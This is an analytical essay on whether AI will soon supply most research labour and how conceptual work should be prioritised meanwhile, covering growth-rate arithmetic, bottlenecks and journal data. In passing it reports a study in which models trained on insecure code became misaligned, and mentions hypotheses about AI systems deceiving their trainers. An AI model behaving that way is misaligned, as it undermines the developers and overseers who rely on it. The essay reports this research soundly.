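# Whether AI will soon do most research, and how to direct conceptual work in the meantime

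## Conceptual research and why its timing is in question

Conceptual research is research that people judge mainly by argument, because neither experiment nor formal proof settles it. Examples include philosophy, the oldest, and long-range strategy, which tries to work out what a government or society should do about developments that have not happened yet. People have always done this work themselves, and slowly. Some forecasters now expect artificial intelligence to take over much of it within years, so people disagree about which conceptual questions are worth a person's time today.

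Suppose a researcher has two free years. She can study how states should govern resources in space, or how AI will change courts, ministries and newspapers next year. She expects AI systems to be able to do either job cheaply within a decade. If she is right, and the systems take the full ten years, her two years of work on space will do little more than give the world an answer about eight years early. Having the answer early matters only if somebody has to make decisions about space in the meantime. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a post from the research nonprofit Forethought, assumes that nobody will. It leaves the division of resources beyond Earth for later, when people can draw on far more AI advice, and lists the effect of AI on institutions among the things that people need to understand soon. To punt a question is to put it off, and a question is puntable if no decision depends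 on its answer before AI makes it much cheaper to answer.

The post's "early period" lasts until a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research has grown a hundredfold. Its rough guess for the length of this period is five years, with a range of something like 1.5 to 15. For a researcher planning two years of work, the short end would mean that AI overtakes her before she finishes on either topic, while the long end would give people thirteen years to use whatever she found.

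Her expectation could also fail for a reason unrelated to timing. An AI system might produce a long, fluent treatise on space governance that was wrong, and people might be unable to tell. An engineer will find out if a bridge design is wrong, but a theorist of space governance may never discover an error, because people check the two kinds of work differently.

### Three kinds of domain

Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which parts of this research people could safely hand to AI, and he sorts research by how it can be checked.

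He calls the simplest kind of domain "number go up", where a researcher tries to improve a score. His example is training a language model to predict internet text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its score, the cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the word that did come next, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, assigning the right word a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 at that point, and assigning it one in a hundred gives 4.6. Researchers can test whether a new training method is an improvement by comparing the losses of the old and new models on text that neither has seen.

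Researchers in normal science, in Carlsmith's sense, have to answer fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well run, whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data, and what that interpretation predicts. Biology and physics are normal sciences, and so is mathematics, because mathematicians have strong and settled ways of checking a proof, even without a computer. One of his examples is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained language models on insecure computer code and found that the models became notably misaligned. A sceptic can repeat the training with different code to see whether the effect survives, and further experiments can often test rival explanations. Carlsmith credits the good record of these fields to formal methods and to data that researchers can go back to and manipulate. Disputes last longer in fields that have less of either. He mentions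 economists, who often cannot run controlled experiments, and physicists whose theories make no testable predictions. The boundary of normal science is therefore gradual, and he calls his own scheme highly simplified.

Neither support is reliable enough in conceptual research. Researchers think about a proposal, argue over it and come to a view, but they do not get to see the answer. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. Within alignment, he includes Nick Bostrom's early argument, made in 2014, for taking the alignment problem seriously. Readers had no superintelligent system to test it on, but they could look for gaps in the reasoning and compare their objections with other people's.

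Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can check the work, not by the talent it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside this definition because physicists could follow its mathematics and test its predictions. A conceptual question can still have a factual answer. A forecast about 2040 will turn out true or false in 2040, but an official who must act on it in 2027 can't wait to find out. Because the definition depends on whether a check is available when someone needs to judge the work, a topic can move into or out of conceptual research as the available checks change. Carlsmith notes that some hypotheses about AI systems deceiving their trainers began as pure theory and became testable as the systems grew more capable.

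Both of the researcher's topics are conceptual by this test, though not equally. We will know within a year or two whether she was right about courts and ministries. That is too late for the officials who had to prepare, but early enough to judge how well she, or an AI system that did the same job, forecasts. Parts of that topic are therefore checkable, meaning that a proof, an experiment, running code or a later outcome can test a proposed answer. A proposal for dividing the resources of space may get no such test for generations, and the part about fairness may never get one.

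Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work that they could not judge alone. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which made the better case. Carlsmith regards it as an open question how far these methods can extend people's judgment.

Conceptual work can produce new concepts or use existing ones. In this literature, an ontology is the set of basic concepts in which a field states its questions. Thane Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* (2024), gives the examples of chemistry, with its atoms, molecules and reactions, and economics, with its agents, resources and trades. His example of a failed ontology is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought materials released when they burned. To account for every experiment, they had to suppose that phlogiston had positive mass in some materials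 and negative mass in metals, which gain weight when they burn. Chemists needed a different set of concepts, which more careful measurement of phlogiston would not have supplied.

Ruthenis connects the search for new ontologies with Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, but Kuhn and Carlsmith use the term "normal science" differently. Kuhn means work within an accepted set of concepts, while Carlsmith means any work that data or proof can check. Relativity was therefore a revolution in Kuhn's sense but counts as normal science in Carlsmith's, because evidence can check it. A philosopher who adds one more objection to a familiar argument, in familiar terms, does conceptual research without changing any ontology. Ruthenis nevertheless puts making ontologies at the core of philosophical reasoning. The philosopher David Manley, who judged the essay for a competition, objected in AI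 Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* that theoretical physicists look for new ontologies too. He distinguishes physics from the philosophy of physics by whether evidence could decide the matter even in principle. This is close to Carlsmith's distinction and seems better than Ruthenis's. Making new concepts still needs its own name, because AI may learn to do strategic research within a fixed ontology before it can devise a good new one, a possibility that *Which questions can't we punt?* raises.

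### What "most research" can mean

"AI will do most research" may mean most of the hours, papers or progress, and it can be true by one measure and false by another.

AI research labour is the research that AI systems can do, measured in the hours human researchers would need to do it. For example, in a field of a thousand people who each work 1,800 hours a year, AI reaches parity when the research tasks it can do in a year would take people 1.8 million hours. This measure doesn't account for how important the tasks are.

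Counting papers is easier but less informative. An AI system that wrote a thousand competent surveys in a night could account for most of a field's papers by the end of the week without changing anyone's mind.

People usually care about progress, which can speed up far less than AI's share of the hours suggests. Imagine a project that takes ten months: seven for reading, coding and drafting, and three for choosing the question and deciding whether the answer holds. If AI does the seven months' work instantly, it accounts for 70 per cent of the original hours, and the project runs 10/3, or about 3.3, times as fast. This factor is called the uplift. The remaining three months are a bottleneck, a step that stays slow when the others speed up and so limits the whole project. If AI then did the reading and drafting in a hundred variants, its share of the hours would climb towards 100 per cent,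 but the project would still take three months. In conceptual research, people also disagree about how to measure progress, so researchers might not notice whether AI was speeding up their field or only doing more of the hours.

The forecast is about the share of research hours that AI will supply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a further claim about progress, that technology might advance by a century in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. That claim needs its own argument, because a reader can accept that AI will supply most research hours by some date and still doubt that most of the philosophy written by then will be any good.

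### How the question arose

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, wrote about philosophy and AI on the forum LessWrong years before chatbots came into common use. LessWrong's *Meta-Philosophy* index lists his "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" for December 2018 and "The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty" for February 2019. "Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy" followed later that February. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, and Dai thought it urgent because a powerful AI that acted on wrong philosophical ideas could waste most of what the future might hold. He described philosophy as what people do with confusing questions that they have no established method for answering. A proof ends an argument in mathematics, but Dai suggested that no fixed number of rounds of argument may be enough to settle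 a question in philosophy. He returned to the subject in September 2023 and January 2024.

A wider group took it up that April, when Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* announced $25,000 in prizes, offered jointly with AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. He defined philosophy much as Carlsmith would define conceptual research a year later, as the search by thinking for answers that one cannot observe. By wisdom he meant thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. In this sense, a plan whose clever steps together defeat its purpose is smart but unwise. The organisers worried that AI developers might learn to automate smart action faster than wise action. The competition drew ninety entries, and the organisers judged only one to be obviously just the work of a language model. Ruthenis took one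 of the four top prizes. Dai had agreed to judge but withdrew from the formal judging because of timing.

Forethought has since become the main organisation working on the question. Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded the group, and in its launch announcement, *Forethought*, they estimated that AI research and development would most likely be mostly automated in two to eight years. Two of its papers from March 2025 suggest somewhat different priorities, as their summaries in Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* show. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that people cannot always leave the challenges of rapid AI progress to future AI systems. Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wanted to speed up the development of AI tools that improve human judgement and coordination, so that they arrive in time to help. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues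 (2026) described such tools in more detail in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, including automated forecasting and scenario planning.

The group has also returned to Dai's original worry. Part of Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, is about whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. In a guest post, *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog accepts that nobody can generally verify the answers to philosophical questions, but argues that AI may come to answer them better than people do. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a later essay in Carlsmith's series, is about the philosophical questions that AI systems will face and that humans cannot answer for them.

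Some people forecast that AI research labour will soon exceed the human total and keep growing. Critics reply that experiments, institutions and human judgement will stay slow and limit the pace of the rest of research. Among people who accept the forecast, some would postpone every question that can wait. Others want people to work on foundations themselves now, because new concepts may be the last thing AI learns to produce. Others would use current AI systems on conceptual questions now, and improve the systems in the process. The objection to relying on AI for conceptual research, now or later, is that it will mislead people, because they may be unable to tell a persuasive wrong answer from a right one.

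## The argument that AI will soon do most research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the fullest version of the forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human research effort grows by a few per cent a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do has been multiplying. If both trends last until AI does as much research as people do, AI will then supply nearly all the growth in research labour, and before long nearly all the labour.

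### How the growth rates combine

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Algorithms have also improved, so that each year developers need only about a third as much computing power to train a model to the same standard. Together, these rates imply that effective training compute grows about 13.5-fold a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse give as "over 10x". The inputs are rough. Estimates of growth in training compute for 2022 to 2024 range from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. As for algorithms, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says that the dispute over when human-level AI will arrive is one of several that depend on software progress, and that few people appreciate how much depends on it.

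The next step is to work out how many copies of a model developers can run. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By early 2025 a cloud company charged about $0.04 for the same amount from a smaller model that scored 73.0 on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 64.8 for GPT-3.5. The price of a given level of performance had fallen 500-fold in under three years, or about tenfold a year. The computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year over the same period. If each copy costs a tenth of what it did a year ago and developers have 2.5 times the computing power, they can run 25 times as many copies.

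The tenfold figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Prices include profit margins, and two models that match on a test of general knowledge may differ considerably at research. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the figure with the rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. But in a footnote they derive a weaker rule for language models: halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute. Under that rule, a tenfold increase in effective training compute would cut running costs only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the number of copies would grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

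Even eightfold growth is far faster than the growth of human research effort. The economist Bloom and his colleagues estimated that this effort grew 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, which the paper rounds to 4. Growing 25-fold is an increase of 2,400 per cent, so the paper puts AI's growth at 600 times the human rate. Comparing percentages exaggerates the gap, however. A quantity that grows 25-fold a year doubles every 2.6 months, and one that grows by 4 per cent a year doubles every 17.7 years, which makes AI's growth about 80 times as fast.

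### How long parity would take

Suppose, for illustration, that AI supplies 1 per cent as much research labour as people do, and that the human total stays the same. AI labour must then grow a hundredfold to match human labour. If it grows *g*-fold a year, that takes ln 100 / ln *g* years, and growing from there to 100 times the human total takes the same number of years again.

| Yearly growth in AI research labour | Years to parity | Years to 100 times the human total |
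|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Fivefold | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Twofold | 6.6 | 13.3 |

At 25-fold growth, AI would reach parity before the researcher with two free years finished her work on space governance. At twofold growth, she would finish more than four years before parity. If the human total grew by 4 per cent a year, parity would come only about a week later in the fastest case and five months later in the slowest. A mistake about the starting point matters more. If AI supplied 0.01 per cent of the human total instead of 1 per cent, fivefold growth would still bring parity only 2.9 years later.

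The 1 per cent matches an illustration in the paper, where MacAskill and Moorhouse start with 100,000 AI researchers in a world with about ten million human ones. They suppose that each of the 100,000 already works at the level of a human expert. The years in the table should therefore be counted from the day AI systems can do an expert's job, and we cannot work out that date from the growth rates.

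### Whether more copies mean more research

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI research effort rises in line with the number of copies, though they acknowledge in a footnote that there is room for disagreement. The assumption is reasonable once a copy can do everything a researcher does, because a thousand more copies are then much like a thousand more researchers. Until then, extra copies run out of useful work. If copies can only read, code and draft, having 25 times as many doesn't help a project that is waiting for someone to choose the question or judge the answer. Ho and Whitfill suggest in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely produce coherent text, would arguably have made little difference to the world.

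In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player alive, played a game against "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves, tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted, and Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this game to show that an improvement in ability can be worth a vast increase in numbers, so counting copies will understate AI's growth once models get cleverer than people. That seems right, but the game also shows that numbers may not make up for a lack of ability. As long as AI systems are worse than people at some part of research, counting copies overstates their contribution to that part.

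Counting the human hours that AI replaces can also mislead. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 300 billion research hours to match one year of its output. If the world has ten million researchers who each work 1,800 hours a year, they work 18 billion hours in total. By that count, AlphaFold did more than sixteen times as much research in a year as all of them combined, even though people still did nearly all other research. The count misleads because nobody would have spent 300 billion hours on protein structures. The paper's formal definition avoids this problem by using the number of extra human researchers who would have made an equally large contribution. But someone then has to judge the size of the contribution, which is hard in biology and harder in philosophy.

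So the date of parity depends on what AI systems can do, and MacAskill and Moorhouse relied on test results available in March 2025. In 18 months, models had gone from little better than guessing to beating experts on a set of doctoral-level science questions. They matched specialists on machine-learning problems with time limits of up to about four hours, and the length of the machine-learning tasks they could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse also reasoned that developers could still raise effective training compute at least a millionfold, about the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, before reaching physical limits. They concluded that parity was likely within two decades and could come well within one.

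The March paper called it fairly likely that AI would match the best human researchers "within the coming years". The version now on Forethought's website is a little more careful and says "within the coming decade or two". It also warns that a high score on the science questions does not mean a model is close to replacing a researcher with a doctorate, since such tests leave out long chains of tasks and knowledge that is hard to write down.

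*State of play of AI progress*, an essay that doubts an intelligence explosion, interprets the test results differently. It argues that rising scores mean AI is getting better at a great many tasks, and that people shouldn't treat these gains as one fast-growing intelligence. It predicts that within a few years AI will be 95 per cent reliable at many tasks it now completes 1 to 5 per cent of the time, without changing the nature of any field. This is a weak objection to the labour forecast. A system that succeeds 95 per cent of the time can take over a task that a system with a 5 per cent success rate barely helps with, so the essay's own prediction would move a great many hours of work from people to AI. The objection is stronger against the hope that AI will remake a field's basic concepts, since reliability at existing tasks may not lead to that.

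### If the trends slow

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect the current rates to last. They think training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before developers run short of electrical power, and perhaps of chips and data. In their moderate scenario, that growth happens over a decade, while algorithmic efficiency improves 1,000-fold and the computing power for running models also grows 10,000-fold. Multiplied together, these give a hundred-billion-fold increase over the decade, or about twelvefold a year.

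Their conservative scenario covers the decade after parity. It assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI does not speed up its own development. Each year, algorithmic efficiency still improves 2.5-fold and the computing power for running models still doubles, so AI research labour grows fivefold a year and about ten million-fold over the decade. (One sentence on the website gives ten billion-fold for this case, which does not match the table beside it.) A sceptic could assume that computing power also stops growing. The 2.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms would still increase AI research labour about 9,500-fold in ten years, and in the example above AI would take five years to get from 1 per cent to parity.

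The paper also claims that total research labour would still grow far faster than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. That depends on what slowing means. Dividing 2,400 per cent by 100 leaves growth of 24 per cent a year, which is much faster than 4 per cent. But if each doubling took 100 times as long, AI research labour would double every 21.5 years, which is slower than human research effort has been growing. Most people who speak of progress slowing down probably mean something like the second.

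Someone who doubts the forecast can say that past trends need not continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that several trends would have to fail at once, and that for life to go on as usual they "must effectively grind to a halt". This reply is weakened by the fact that the trends all depend on money from the same investors. A company that stops buying chips can do less training, run fewer copies of its models, and run fewer of the experiments its staff use to find better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill report that from late 2022 onwards, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models across the field improved about threefold. Nobody knows how fast algorithms would improve if spending and staff stopped growing, but the conservative scenario assumes they would improve almost as fast as before even though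 training runs no longer grow.

The website version also concedes that developers seem to be gaining less than they used to from enlarging the first stage of training, and have turned to training models to reason by trial and error. It grants that the gains from this method, too, must eventually slow to the pace at which total computing power grows.

### From research labour to progress

To get from labour to progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation that economists use to explain growth:

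dA/dt = R^λ A^φ

*A* is the level of technology. Economists measure it by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. dA/dt is the rate at which *A* rises. *R* is research labour, human and AI together. The exponent λ captures duplicated effort, and φ captures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. The right side would normally include a constant factor, but choosing suitable units makes it 1.

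If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. But the more people work at the same time, the more often two of them do the same thing. The paper sets λ at 0.75, so doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.75, or about 1.7, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 32. MacAskill and Moorhouse think 0.75 may be too low for AI. They cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent loss to the falling average talent of recruits as research expands. AI copies would not get less talented as their number grew. On the other hand, a hundred copies of one model may have the same idea more often than a hundred people would, which would lower λ.

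A positive φ would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier. The evidence for the whole economy suggests the reverse. From 1930 to 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold, and technology advanced no faster at the end than at the beginning. The paper's figures imply a φ of −1.4. (The paper states the equation in terms of growth rates, with an exponent β equal to 1 − φ, or 2.4.) With this value, keeping technology growing at the same percentage rate after it has doubled takes about nine times as many researchers.

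When research labour grows steadily by 4 per cent a year, technology in this model grows by 4 × λ/(1 − φ), or 1.25, per cent a year. Over a century, that is a gain of about 3.5-fold. "A century in a decade" means making the same gain in ten years, so technology must grow ten times as fast. Because of duplicated effort, a tenfold speed-up requires 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times the research labour. Because ideas get harder to find, labour must also keep growing by 40 per cent a year to hold the new pace. After ten years, it is about 620 times its starting level. If labour grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it must double roughly every year, which is about a thousandfold increase over the decade.

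In the conservative scenario, the increase is ten-million-fold. Putting that into the equation, MacAskill and Moorhouse get a fiftyfold rise in technology in ten years, which would have taken more than 300 years at the normal pace. Research needs experiments and equipment as well as thinking, so they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, and the increase in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times that.

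This apparently enormous margin depends on the shape of a curve far outside the range where anyone has observed it. Economists estimated the equation's exponents from a period in which research labour grew about twentyfold. A footnote in the paper, which credits the point to the economist Phil Trammell, tries a different curve, on which each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. This could happen if most of the extra researchers ended up waiting for one another's results. For small changes from today's numbers, the two curves agree. With ten million times the labour, the second curve gives technological growth of 19.6 per cent a year, compared with the roughly 15 per cent needed for a century of progress in a decade on the footnote's slightly higher baseline. That result leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse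 admit that the case is no longer clear once this is included. Changing the curve therefore reduces the projected progress from three centuries' worth to possibly less than one.

AI researchers seem more doubtful than MacAskill and Moorhouse that AI labour would lead to rapid progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports a survey in which Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the period after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years. The two forecasts are not strictly comparable, because one covers two years and the other ten. Still, the survey question assumed machines more capable than ones that only match human researchers, and most respondents thought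 explosive growth within two years was unlikely even then.

The equation also has very little to do with philosophy. MacAskill and Moorhouse's opening list of what the last century produced includes human rights, feminism and new theories of ethics, along with radar and penicillin. Productivity figures hardly reflect the first three. They also argue that progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could produce a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. By the same reasoning, those fields could produce it even if philosophy made no progress.

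### The software feedback loop

The conservative scenario leaves out the possibility that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI algorithms. Better algorithms would let developers run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, on the same chips, and these would find still better algorithms. Most inventions do little to speed up their own improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959 that saved researchers trips to the library. Some of those researchers designed photocopiers at Xerox, so the machine did speed up the development of its successor, but the effect faded almost immediately.

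The research equation shows when a loop would keep going. Let *A* now stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling the software's efficiency lets developers run twice as many AI researchers, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(λ+φ). The percentage growth rate of *A* then rises over time if λ + φ is more than 1, or equivalently if λ/(1 − φ) is more than 1. Researchers call this ratio *r*, and it is the number of times that software quality doubles when total research input doubles once. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. The figures for the whole economy give an *r* of only 0.31, but *r* may be much higher for software, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

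Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were above 1, but the ranges also included values below 1. They do not trust the data much. For instance, one of their measures of research input is the number of papers on language processing, but residual connections, an important part of modern language models, owe a great deal to work on vision.

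Their more serious worry is computing power. People who improve algorithms have to test them, and the tests use chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computing power and a third on staff. In economists' simplest formula for combining two inputs, increasing labour alone then has only a third of the effect of increasing both labour and chips, so *r* has to be divided by three, which puts it below 1 in all three fields. If labour can't substitute for chips at all, the loop fails whatever the value of *r*.

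*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far AI labour can replace computing power, a quantity for which nobody has a good estimate. A blog post with almost the same title, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a formula in which labour can replace computing power up to a point. With one plausible setting of the formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold. That limit would rule out a runaway process but still allow several years of ordinary software progress in a few months, as long as there were better algorithms left to find.

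Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate the size of such a burst. Besides *r*, their model depends on how much AI first speeds up software research, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much effort parallel researchers waste. They "guess" that there is about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten. Ho and Whitfill think that theory and existing data have little more to offer here, and would rather see experiments. In one they propose, an organisation would randomly assign its researchers computing budgets of different sizes, then compare how much each researcher improved the algorithms.

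## The argument that human bottlenecks will hold research back

Ho and Whitfill worried that AI researchers would run short of chips, but other critics expect a shortage of people. Somebody has to choose the questions, read the answers and decide which to believe, however many chips there are. If AI can't speed up those steps, a huge increase in research labour may bring only a modest increase in progress.

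### How one slow step limits a project

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days. AI does 90 days of the work a hundred times faster, in 0.9 of a day, and the other ten days take as long as ever. The project now takes 10.9 days, so it runs about 9.2 times as fast. In general, when a share *s* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *k* times faster, the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

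and its upper limit is 1/*s*, which for the earlier ten-month project was 10/3.

| Share of the work that does not speed up | Speed-up if the rest runs 100 times faster | Upper limit, however fast the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| Two-thirds | 1.49 | 1.5 |

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks software development belongs near the bottom of this table. In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that a person can answer for. Building (coding and debugging) was perhaps a third of the work before AI, and he thinks the other two parts may even be growing. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) reports a similar result for the whole economy from the economist Chad Jones. Thinking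 work makes up about a third of output, and automating all of it would raise output by only 50 per cent.

Running many projects at once does not remove the limit. If a project that once took 100 days of a researcher's time still needs ten days of her judgement, she can finish at most ten times as many projects a year. The century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe requires a tenfold speed-up, so if a tenth of research stayed at human speed, unlimited AI labour would only just achieve it.

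The limit rises if AI takes over part of the slow work. If AI halves the ten days in the example, the project runs 17 times as fast. AI could also make the slow days more productive. A researcher who spends ten days testing one idea gets more from them if AI has already thrown out the nine worst candidates. Agrawal and colleagues' own model works this way. They treat scientific productivity as the product of four factors, for finding questions, having ideas, designing things to test, and testing them. Doubling any factor doubles the product, so the formula sets no upper limit on productivity, although they discuss bottlenecks at length. They also assume, without claiming to have shown it, that human judgement will remain hard for AI for about ten years.

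### More papers without more progress

The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress stayed constant or slowed over the same period. They call this the production-progress paradox and expect AI to make it worse.

Progress is hard to measure, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on several rough indicators. In one survey, scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries and rated early twentieth-century ones about as important as later ones, despite the growth in funding and staff. About 90 per cent of the papers behind the 1970 Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only half were. That could mean that great discoveries have become rarer, or that committees take longer to recognise them. Another study found that a shrinking share of papers disrupts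 earlier work, but critics attribute the result to changing citation habits or a plotting error. In a reply to readers of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they present five lines of evidence because findings like this one are preliminary.

The paradox alone is not an argument against AI labour. If progress is slow because ideas get harder to find, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, science needs all the extra labour it can get. Narayanan and Kapoor need the stronger claim that producing more papers slows progress down. Their mechanism comes from Chu and Evans, who found that when a field publishes very many papers a year, scholars' attention goes to the ones that are already famous. Scientists can read only so much, so too few may read about an unfamiliar idea for it to catch on, and researchers with careers to protect have good reason to stay close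 to well-known work. This is plausible, but citations are a poor measure of what people learn, and big fields may differ from small ones in other ways.

Their next concern is that AI will keep wrong theories alive. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements very well by adding epicycles, small circles on top of the main orbits. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better predictions would never have led astronomers to put the Sun at the centre, and that AI may produce the equivalent of epicycles in every field. They cite Vafa and colleagues, whose model, trained on ten million planetary orbits, predicted orbits extremely well without learning the law of gravity. The history of astronomy does not fully support their argument, since Kepler's ellipses did improve predictions and Galileo's telescope showed phases of Venus that the old system could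 not explain. Still, somebody had to propose the new theory before the evidence could favour it. Hao and colleagues, whom the essay also cites, looked at six fields and found that papers using AI were more likely to solve known problems than to raise new ones.

In the essay's last argument, Narayanan and Kapoor say they fear that AI will supply many fields at once with answers that nobody has a motive to understand. Their example is foliations, a topic in geometry. As a graduate student, the mathematician William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations. Other mathematicians then began to leave the field, although he thought plenty of interesting questions remained. His papers were hard to follow, and mathematicians get credit for proving theorems, so newcomers saw little reason to learn the subject. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that pure mathematics is an extreme case. Someone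 who wants a weather forecast can use it without understanding how the model produced it.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay describes AI that is much like the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts it opposes are about very different future systems. The objection works well against the argument about epicycles, because a sufficiently able AI might propose the better theory itself. It is weaker against the argument about attention, because excellent papers compete for the same readers as mediocre ones.

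### Judging and filtering

In *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, the political scientist Ryan Briggs expects much cheap AI-assisted research to be sound. He thinks the bottleneck will then move from producing research to using it, as people struggle to decide which claims to trust (he calls this adjudication) and which deserve their attention.

He writes that to judge a claim, people have to ask whether it is coherent, whether the researchers tested it properly, and whether the result would hold on new data. He expects AI to do most of the first two checks soon, because they use information people already have. Collecting new data will stay slow. Software can also partly automate choosing what to read by looking for technically correct papers. But choosing the best work to fund or reward depends on what people value, so different readers will need different filters.

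Faster research also removes a clue that readers now use. They can infer from a paper that took a year to write that its author thought the question worth a year, but they can infer much less from one that took an afternoon. Still, AI has a low standard to beat, because by Briggs's account, published statistically significant results are about three times as large as the results researchers get when they repeat the studies.

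Recent figures from journals fit his prediction, at least for the short run. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News?*, reported that journals using ScholarOne, the submission system he runs, received 33 per cent more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The previous year's increase was 17 per cent. Submissions rose 81 per cent at the smallest journals and 20 per cent at the largest. For every paper they accepted, editors rejected 1.69 without review in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. Dahl says his data cannot distinguish poor AI-assisted work from real growth in research. One reader of his post, citing a report Dahl had linked, added that researchers' availability to review papers fell by almost a third between 2018 and 2024.

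The most detailed study comes from *Organization Science*, a management journal. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used a detection program to estimate the share of each submission's abstract that AI had written. The journal received 42 per cent more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before, and papers with at least some AI writing accounted for the whole increase. Editors invited revisions of 11.9 per cent of the papers with little or no AI writing, but only 3.2 per cent of those that seemed mostly AI-written. In comparisons between papers by the same author, AI writing no longer made a statistically significant difference to editors' decisions. The gap may therefore depend more on who relies on AI than on how AI changes a paper.

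These rates still give authors a reason to submit many AI-written papers. At 3.2 per cent each, four AI-written papers bring slightly more invitations to revise, on average, than one human-written paper at 11.9 per cent, but editors have to handle four papers instead of one. Real Nous' *Time for Slow Philosophy* points out that 3.2 per cent would be a decent success rate at many philosophy journals. Career incentives seem to matter too, since Gartenberg and colleagues found a larger rise in AI-assisted submissions from business schools that had responded strongly to an earlier ranking based on publication counts.

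*Organization Science* coped by recruiting more volunteers, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to 60. Reviewers had also begun to use AI, and over 30 per cent of recent reviews contained some AI writing. The AI-written reviews covered a narrower range of topics than human ones, with more about theory and less about data. They had no detectable effect on decisions, and Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably ignored them.

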